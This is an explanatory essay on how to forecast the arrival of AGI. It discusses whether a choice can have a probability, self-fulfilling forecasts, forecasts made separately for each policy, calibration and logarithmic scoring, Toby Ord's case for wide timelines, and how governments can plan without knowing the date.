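### Can a choice have a probability?

These calculations give a government's decision a probability, as if it were the result of a coin toss. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people cannot assign probabilities to the acts they are still choosing between, a thesis often put as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One argument for it has three steps:

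1. To deliberate about several options, a person must regard all of them as open.
2. If the person knows their own beliefs and values and is certain of choosing rationally, they can work out that they will not choose any option that is worse than another.
3. They must then give each of the worse options a probability of zero. Those options are no longer open, so there is nothing left to deliberate about.

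Levi concluded that a person cannot predict their own choice and still be making it.

Another argument, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also made, is that bets can't measure how likely people think their own choices are. A standard way to measure how likely people think an event is is to ask what odds they would accept in a bet on it. Suppose the head of an AI company is deciding whether to pause training, and somebody offers the executive a large bet that pays out if the company pauses. The executive can accept the bet, order the pause and collect the money. The odds the executive would accept therefore show how much the pause would cost the company, rather than how likely the executive thinks it is.

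Several philosophers disagree, including James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek. They reply that the second argument shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such beliefs, just as water has a temperature even if the thermometer warms it. The first argument requires people to be certain that they will choose rationally, and few are. Someone who has broken every previous diet can sincerely debate whether to have dessert while thinking that they probably will, and it would be strange to say that they have no idea what they will do.

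The dispute matters less for AI forecasts than it may seem, because Levi's thesis applies only to the person deciding. He did not deny that an outsider could predict the decision. A forecaster who has no say in American policy can give odds on what the president will do, and the president can give odds on what China will do. Since no single person decides when the world will build AGI, almost everyone is an outsider to most of the decisions.

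The thesis applies more strongly to a few powerful people. When Amodei predicts the date of powerful AI, he is partly predicting what his own company will do. He can avoid this problem by forecasting what would happen under each decision open to him. Scott Alexander's 15% chance of a well-designed pause is a forecast of this kind, because it is the chance that negotiations would succeed if the US government wanted a pause. A president could use that figure while still deciding whether to negotiate.

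Outsiders can make such forecasts, but nobody knows how good the forecasts are. Grace and colleagues warn that the AI researchers they surveyed might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's progress. The researchers also disagreed about which way policy should go. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 39% chose faster and 27% chose the current pace.

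### Forecasts that change what happens

An outsider's published forecast may influence the event it predicts, because other people can act on the forecast. This effect is called *reflexivity*.

Moore's law is the best-known example in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers came to treat the pace as a target, and from the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps showing what each generation of chips would need. Equipment makers could then time their work to match everyone else's. Moore later called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. But a shared target could only coordinate effort, and the companies still slowed down when transistors became too hard to shrink.

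Predictions of AGI may also help bring it about by attracting money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI have this effect and are unusually durable. Ordinary hype tends to end in disappointment when the product fails to appear. *Deep hype* is the promise that a technology will transform civilization at some vague future point, so investors have no clear moment to conclude that it has failed. A technology with no definite use can also survive setbacks more easily than one with a specific purpose, such as insulin, because its promoters can redefine the goal. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that such promises make rapid progress look inevitable and regulation look obsolete, which would make a slowdown less likely.

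The paper is a theoretical analysis of statements by AGI's promoters. It does not measure how much investment any forecast attracted, so it gives no estimate of how far hype has moved the date. Its description also fits some forecasts better than others. A promise of AGI "eventually" is almost impossible to check, but by the start of 2028 anyone will be able to check whether AI has replaced a company's research staff.

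The AI Futures Project would like its own forecast to have the opposite effect. In the November post that predicted automated AI researchers for 2027, Lifland and colleagues also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice, AGI would come later than the post predicted, partly because of the post itself. The forecast would not have been wrong, because it applied only if nobody substantially slowed down, but nobody could score it either. If the pause lasted only a few months, people could also argue about whether it was substantial.

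Reflexivity does not always make accurate public forecasts impossible. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that in some cases a forecaster can allow for people's reactions and still be right. Let R(d) be the number of years AGI will actually take if the forecaster publishes a wait of d years. The forecaster needs a value of d for which

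R(d) = d

Such a value must exist if R changes without jumps and always stays between some earliest and latest possible wait. R(d) is then at least d at the earliest wait and at most d at the latest, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI would take 6 years if nobody slowed down, but governments alarmed by a short forecast delay it by six months for each year the forecast falls below 18. If a forecaster publishes the technical estimate of 6 years, governments delay AGI by 6 years, and it arrives after 12. If the forecaster publishes 10 years instead, governments delay AGI by 4 years, and it arrives after 10, as predicted.

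The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. Suppose the wait is 6 years if governments do nothing, but they agree on a 30-year halt if the published wait is under 8 years. Any forecast under 8 years then makes the wait 36 years, and any other forecast leaves it at 6, so no single published date can come true. Treaties are rather like this, since governments either sign them or don't. A forecaster might avoid the problem by publishing probabilities, as long as the chance of a treaty rises smoothly as those probabilities become more alarming.

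To allow for human choices, a forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast. Chipmakers' reactions to Moore's law were easy to predict because every chipmaker benefited from keeping pace with it. But the same AGI forecast might frighten one government into a pause and persuade another to spend more, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how either would react.

### One forecast for each policy

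A forecaster who cannot predict policy could publish a separate range for each possible policy. Sarma and colleagues favor a version of this and compare it with military planning, in which officials prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. A government could learn from the invented table above, but not from the single mean of 10.25 years, that slowing AI adds about four years on average and a long halt adds nineteen.

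Climate scientists had a similar argument around 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. Their assumptions differed on factors including population, economic growth and technology, and none included new policies to limit climate change. The IPCC declined to say which scenario was most likely. In 2001 it combined the scenarios with a range of climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, but it didn't assign probabilities within that range.

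The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the extreme results were. If the experts refused to give probabilities, readers would invent their own. For example, a reader who assumed that all temperatures in the IPCC's range were equally likely would calculate a 52% chance of warming above 3.5°C, although no scientist had endorsed that assumption.

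Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that the probabilities of natural science don't apply to social choices. Scientists can repeat measurements of a physical quantity, but the world's economy will develop only once, and its parts depend on one another. They feared that probabilities would give guesses about society an appearance of scientific precision. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published probabilities anyway. They treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and found a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C, which made the ends of the IPCC's range look very improbable. This interval was useful only to readers who accepted equal odds for the scenarios, and Grübler and Nakićenović had argued that there was no good reason to accept them.

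The IPCC still publishes a separate projection for each emissions scenario. Its 2021 report gives likely warming by the end of the century of 1.3 to 2.4°C in a low-emissions scenario and 3.3 to 5.7°C in a very high one, compared with the late 19th century. But because the experts gave no probabilities for the scenarios, readers supplied their own, as Schneider had feared. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained, also in *Nature*, that researchers and journalists often presented the highest-emissions scenario as "business as usual", even though it had become increasingly implausible.

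Separate forecasts for each policy would be less informative for AI than for climate. The two climate ranges do not overlap, which shows that the choice of emissions matters more than the remaining scientific uncertainty. But Lifland's range assuming no slowdown runs from 2027 to 2070, and the range for almost any plausible policy would overlap with most of it. A forecaster could still compare the medians, or estimate how many years a policy would add if everything else stayed the same.

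The last comparison can mislead because governments are more likely to restrict AI when it is advancing quickly. Another invented example has two equally likely worlds. Without a pause, AGI takes 4 years in the fast world and 30 in the slow one. Governments have a 50% chance of pausing in the fast world and a 5% chance in the slow one, and a pause always adds 5 years. Since 10 out of 11 pauses happen in the fast world, the average wait is about 11 years with a pause and 21 without. Someone comparing the two forecasts might wrongly conclude that pauses bring AGI forward by about a decade.

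Forecasters who want to help a government decide should therefore ask how much later AGI would arrive if the government imposed a pause now, given everything already known about the pace of AI, instead of asking "When will AGI arrive if there is a pause?" In the example, a pause delays AGI by 5 years in either world, so the government can rely on that figure without knowing which world it is in.

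## Is a range of decades informative

Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years away. A forecast that wide is very hard to prove wrong, and few of today's readers will live to see the end of the interval. Arrival in 2032, 2060 or 2110 would fall inside it, and arrival outside it would be only weak evidence against the forecast, since Ord gives that a one-in-five chance.

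A wide range also lets readers choose the date they like. A company looking for investors can point to the early end, a minister who would rather spend the money elsewhere can point to the late end, and both can say that an expert finds their date credible. The wide range may just be a respectable way to admit ignorance. Ord came close to agreeing in July 2026, when he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the best short summary of when AI will arrive is "We don't know".

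### Why people prefer narrow estimates

People seem to think less of an estimate when its range is wide. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three experiments in which participants ranked estimates by preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the results. Respondents saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. Nine in ten preferred the narrow estimate, even though only the wide one contained the correct answer.

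They had a point. Somebody who relied on the narrow estimate to order flags for the building would have ended up 9 to 19 short, while the wide one would have left them wondering whether to order 50 or 300. Yaniv and Foster explain the preference as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as

(t − m) / g

where t is the true answer, m is the middle of the estimate and g is its width. The result is 1.4 for the narrow estimate and −0.06 for the wide one, so the wide one is far more accurate by this measure. But people also give credit for a small g, and here that credit outweighed the error.

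Forecasters who want to please their listeners will therefore give ranges that are too narrow. In the 1997 experiments, 43 people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. The ranges contained the true answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median respondent would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. Experts' ranges were also too narrow in earlier research that Yaniv and Foster cite. Business managers gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries, and those intervals contained the true value 38% to 58% of the time.

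Yaniv and Foster add that listeners reward a forecaster immediately for being informative, but can reward accuracy only once the answer is known. For AGI that may take decades, so the temptation to sound precise is unusually strong. These results come from trivia questions, not forecasts, so they don't show that any particular AI forecaster is overconfident. They do suggest being more suspicious of Kokotajlo's three-year interval for the automated coder than of Lifland's 43-year one, although Kokotajlo's looks more useful.

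The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author defend narrow guesses. They argue that people asked who will win a nomination may name one candidate, even when they know they could be wrong, because naming two would tell the listener less. The guess isn't meant to express everything they believe. Asking for probabilities instead doesn't always help. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), a study of national security professionals, found that putting numbers on their estimates made people more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. People do better if they first divide all the possible answers into intervals and say how likely each one is, which is close to what Ord and Kokotajlo do when they draw a whole curve.

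### Calibration and sharpness

Statisticians judge whether a forecast is too wide by two properties, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events happen, and *sharpness* is how narrowly the forecast concentrates its probability. A forecast should be as sharp as possible without losing calibration.

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster announces 80% on two days in seven and 10% on the others, and it rains on 80% and 10% of those days respectively. These forecasts are just as well calibrated and much sharper. A third forecaster, who always announces either 0% or 100% and is often wrong, is the sharpest and least trustworthy of the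 three. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) treats calibration as a necessary condition for trusting a forecast's intervals.

By this standard, a range of decades is a fault only if the forecaster had evidence that could have narrowed it. This is much harder to check for AGI than for rain, because AGI will arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a record of correct or incorrect AGI dates to examine, and that good calibration on short-term, clear questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones. But two forecasts of a single event can be compared by how much probability each assigned to what happened.

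### The logarithmic score

The simplest way to make that comparison is the logarithmic score, which I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion, proposed in 1952:

score = ln(p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. Every other score is negative, down to minus infinity for a forecaster who gave the outcome no chance. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) recommends the rule because it combines calibration and sharpness in one number.

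The rule also removes the incentive to exaggerate or be vague. Suppose a forecaster believes AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within ten years. If they report 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × ln(0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3), or −0.61. Reporting 95% to sound decisive lowers it to −0.93, and reporting 50% to sound cautious lowers it to −0.69. Under a rule that checked only whether the arrival date fell inside their range, they could always score well by making the range enormous.

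Two hypothetical forecasters show how width affects the score. Forecaster A spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 1 and 5 years from now, and the remaining 10% evenly between 5 and 100 years. Forecaster B spreads the probability *log-uniformly* from 1 to 100 years, so each doubling of the wait gets the same share. For example, arrival between 2 and 4 years from now is as likely as arrival between 20 and 40.

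| AGI arrives | A's probability | B's probability | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 years from now | 22.5% | 6.2% | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 15 to 16 years from now | 0.1% | 1.4% | −6.9 | −4.3 |

A gains 1.3 points if AGI arrives early and loses 2.6 if it arrives late. If these were the only possible outcomes, early arrival would need more than about a 67% chance for A to be the better bet.

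Two years are a poor sample of a century, but comparing the forecasts over the whole century leads to a similar conclusion. If A's probabilities are correct, A will beat B by about 0.8 points on average. If B's are correct, B will beat A by about 1.15. Someone who thinks one of them must be right, but doesn't know which, should choose A only if A has better than a 59% chance of being right. The threshold is above 50% because the narrow forecast loses by more when it is wrong than it wins by when it is right.

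The first scores can be calculated within a few years. If AGI has not arrived after five years, A, which gave that outcome a 10% chance, scores −2.3, and B, which gave it 65%, scores −0.4. A reader who initially trusted the two equally should then think B about 87% likely to be the better guide.

### What Ord's wide range rules out

Ord's range is more informative than its endpoints suggest. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and his median is 2038, about twelve years after he published it. These two estimates and the ends of his 80% interval divide the future as follows.

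| Time from early 2026 | Ord's probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 10% | 3.3% |
| 3 to 5 years | About 10% | About 5% |
| 5 to 12 years | About 30% | About 4.3% |
| 12 to 100 years | 40% | 0.5% |
| After 100 years | 10% | Not applicable |

Arrival is about nine times as likely in an average year before 2038 as in an average year in the rest of the century-long range. Ord puts the chance of arrival between years 3 and 5 at about 10%. A reader who heard only "3 to 100 years" and assumed each year was equally likely would put it at less than 2%.

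These probabilities are informative because they contradict well-known forecasts on both sides. Amodei, one of the industry's optimists, was almost certain in 2025 that very powerful AI would exist by 2030, while Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will take until 2031 or later. Davidson's method, which uses historical base rates, gave AGI only an 8% chance by 2036, while interpolating between Ord's figures gives about 40%. The three men define their targets differently, but their forecasts differ too much for definitions to explain easily.

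### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks everyone should have a wide distribution, not just people who have studied the question less than he has. His main argument is that someone who adopts a narrow range has to believe that informed colleagues who expect a very different date have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly. Ord finds that hard to justify, because when two equally informed people disagree, each is right about half the time. Many of those colleagues also come from other fields and use evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well.

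A Forethought essay suggests that combining the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice for readers. The logarithmic score gives this some support. An equal mixture of three curves always gives what happened at least a third of the probability that the best curve gave it, so the mixture's score is at most ln(3), or about 1.1 points, below the best. Choosing a single curve that turns out to be wrong can lower the score far more, as A's −6.9 shows. But if even the best of the three curves scores badly, the mixture will too, and mixing doesn't correct a mistake that all three forecasters share.

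His other evidence is that individual experts have wide distributions, including those known for short timelines. A reader of the essay added a more striking example from the AI Futures Project's forecasts at the time. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

Ord worries about people reducing such a distribution to a single year. Academics may intend the year as a median, but most listeners treat it as a deadline after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because of the AI 2027 scenario.

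#### Hedging

A government faced with a wide range of dates should prepare for both early and late ones, rather than pick whichever suits it. Ord compares such a government with a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan because it has no time to build earthworks against an eruption next year. It should also start on the earthworks, so that it doesn't waste the time if the eruption is ten years away. It shouldn't wait for the experts to agree, since they may not do so until an eruption is imminent.

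For AI, he recommends *hedging*, which here means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments hedge far too little, while people who already work on AI safety may go too far and bet on an early date.

If transformative AI arrived late, the world would also have changed by then. In 2028, the American president and the leading companies would probably be the same as today. By 2035, a financial crash might have removed some of those companies, China might have a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy. Ord concludes that people should be wary of plans that depend on today's politics, and of giving up their principles to please whoever is now in power.

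#### Slow projects

Ord's most practical argument is about work that takes years to pay off. He estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real effect on the world. His figures give a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. It is therefore still a better choice than a quick project if it would otherwise have been more than 1.25 times as valuable. For a ten-year project, interpolating between his figures leaves about 59% of the value, so the project has to be about 1.7 times as valuable. Since people's best option is often several times better than their second best, he guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years would still be the best about half the time after this discount.

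Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he feared that AGI was too close. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of specialists. These examples show that a person who had assumed a very short timeline in 2016 would have missed some good opportunities. But Ord picked these successes afterwards, so they can't tell us how often slow projects work.

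The discount grows quickly as timelines shorten. Forecaster A, who sees only a 10% chance that AGI takes more than five years, should choose the book only if it would be at least ten times as valuable as the quick project.

### Objections to broad timelines

One commenter accepted most of Ord's argument but still thought that most people working on AI should focus on the possibility that it arrives early. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Work aimed at an early date is easier to plan, because less will have changed by then, and it does more good, because an early arrival is more dangerous. It also tends to remain useful if AI arrives late, but work designed for a distant date is often useless if AI arrives early.

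Ord agrees about many of these advantages but rejects advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He told Wiblin that people should specialize, with some preparing for an early date and others for a late one, so that the community covers both.

Their disagreement depends partly on the probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's work does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. At Ord's 20%, early arrival accounts for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units of expected good and late arrival for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it makes sense to divide the effort. At 50%, early arrival accounts for 1.5 and late arrival for 0.5, so most people should concentrate on the early case.

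Another reader doubted that planning for early arrival does so little harm. The reader argued that AI companies justify pushing the technology forward by saying that it is coming soon anyway and that responsible developers should be in front. If so, a mistaken belief in an early date could help bring the actual date forward.

Another complaint was that safety researchers are hedging against the wrong thing. They put much of their effort into *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people want, but a short timeline leaves little time for that research. On this view, a proper hedge against an early singularity would put more effort into delaying it.

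The most damaging objection to Ord's forecast is that its target is vague. He suggests several signs of transformative AI, such as the ability to take over the world, a doubling in the rate of technological progress, or half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. A commenter pointed out that these could happen at very different times, and that people might argue for years about whether any of them had happened. Ord accepted both points, but he wants to know how long people have to prepare, and he could not find a precise definition that would serve that purpose. With a measurable target, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote workers, people would argue about the last 1% of jobs and would still have to estimate how that date relates to the danger.

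This is a reasonable defense of the definition as a planning tool, but it weakens the statistical defense of the range. People can't calculate a forecast's logarithmic score if they can't agree on whether the event has happened. Ord could reduce the problem by also giving probabilities for a few measurable events.

To explain a wide range to people who don't think in probability curves, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another participant proposed giving the dates for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, much as American colleges publish the range of their students' test scores. Either approach would make it harder for listeners to remember only the date they prefer.

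### When a wide range is enough to make a decision

People can often make a good decision without knowing the date. If a disaster would cost L, preparation would prevent the whole loss, and the preparation costs C, then preparing is worthwhile whenever

p > C / L

where p is the chance that the disaster happens while the preparation is still useful. If preparing costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, it pays at any probability above 5%. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance over the relevant period and one who gives it 50% should therefore offer the same advice, even though they may have spent years arguing with each other.

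This applies to much of the disagreement over AI. Ord gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, and Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity over a similar period. Both could support a precaution that costs 5% of the damage it prevents without changing their minds about the date.

The same method shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that preparation costs 5, the loss is 100, and delaying the work by a year would save a tenth of the cost, or 0.5. If the delay leaves the world unprotected for one extra year, it is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that year is below 0.5%. Ord's figures average more than 3% a year over the next three years.

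Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any precaution if people exaggerate the loss or ignore part of the cost. Badly designed rules might favor large companies that can afford to comply, discourage useful research, or stop people from using current AI for defense. These harms are hard to measure because nobody can list the inventions that were never made. If including them raised the cost of a precaution from 5% to 30% of the loss, a 10% chance of AGI would no longer justify it but a 50% chance still would, so the forecasters' disagreement about dates would matter again.

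### When the choice depends on the date

Ord gave Wiblin an example of such a choice. European governments might consider building their own advanced AI to avoid depending on the United States. Starting would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but the project could be the most important thing they do if it is ten years away.

Suppose, for illustration, that the project would take seven years and cost half of what it would be worth if it finished in time. The governments should go ahead only if there is at least a 50% chance that transformative AI takes longer than seven years. Ord's figures imply a chance of about 71%, so he should favor the project. Kokotajlo, in the forecast that Ord reproduced, gave only a 37% chance to dates after the next presidential term ends in January 2033, so he should oppose it. Their ranges overlap almost completely but lead to opposite decisions.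 Kokotajlo's more recent forecasts are even less favorable to the project.

A student thinking of leaving university to campaign against superintelligence faces a similar choice. They can make that sacrifice only once, and its value depends heavily on whether the critical period comes before or after they would have graduated.

The two kinds of decision also differ in how much a better forecast would improve them. Suppose the European project costs 50, has a 60% chance of finishing in time, and is worth 100 only if it does. Going ahead has an expected gain of 10. With a perfect forecast, the governments would build it only in the 60% of cases where it would finish in time. Their expected gain would rise to 30, so the forecast is worth 20.

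Suppose there is a 30% chance that the governments will need the precaution that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100. A perfect forecast would let them avoid paying for it in the other 70% of cases, which saves only 3.5. No real forecast is perfect, so both figures are upper limits. Research on timelines is most useful to people who face a close decision and would lose a lot by getting it wrong.

### Planning without a date

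Sarma and colleagues want governments to put less effort into finding the right date and more into preparing for several possible dates. Early AGI would be one of the scenarios in their military-style planning, and the conditional forecasts described earlier would show how far investment or diplomacy might move the date.

Officials would also decide in advance what evidence should make them revise their plans. Two proposed triggers are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and the automation of more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials would review any plan that assumes AGI is far away.

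The software trigger may be close. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is 2.3 doublings from the 16-hour time horizon that METR measured in March 2026. At the doubling times used earlier, AI would reach 80 hours between about October 2026 and mid-2027, though only at a 50% success rate. METR's current tasks can't measure horizons of that length reliably, so AI could pass the trigger without anyone being able to confirm it.

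Even a clear trigger might not lead to action. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, but no single such milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise using the indicators to help officials interpret new evidence and discuss it in the same terms, rather than tying an automatic response to each one.

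Wood uses the word "tripwire" for a safeguard inside AI companies. On Transpolitica, he argues that before making any major change to an AI system, developers should check whether it could cause a sudden jump in ability, and then watch for "canary signals" that one is coming. He admits that experts disagree about which signals are meaningful, but points out that people can know how bad an event would be without knowing when to expect it. If a terrorist wired a nuclear bomb to a randomly decaying atom, people couldn't predict when it would explode, but they would still know enough to decide to evacuate.

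Different policies need different amounts of warning. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in the laboratory, because a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Officials should assume the shorter plausible timelines when planning these measures. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecast, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Governments can adjust help for displaced workers to the unemployment they observe, but new benefit and retraining systems take years to set up, so some of that work has to start before people lose their jobs.

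Much of this plan would fail if AGI arrived in the next few years, because many of the proposed institutions wouldn't be ready and an annual review of the evidence would be too slow. Sarma and colleagues respond that governments should start now with whatever they can finish quickly.

Some people conclude that the field already spends too much time on timelines. One campaigner for an indefinite pause in AI development argues that a good plan should work across the whole range of plausible dates, so a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably a bad one. The campaigner has seen people abandon promising projects that would have peaked around 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and choose something worse. They treated the median forecast as a deadline, although there was a 50% chance they had longer.

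A critic replied that detailed forecasts have persuaded people in government to take AI seriously, and that knowing the date more precisely would still improve many important decisions. Both can be right, because they are considering different decisions. The campaigner would ask for a pause whether the chance of AGI in the next five years was 10% or 50%, but the difference would matter to a European official deciding whether to start a seven-year project.
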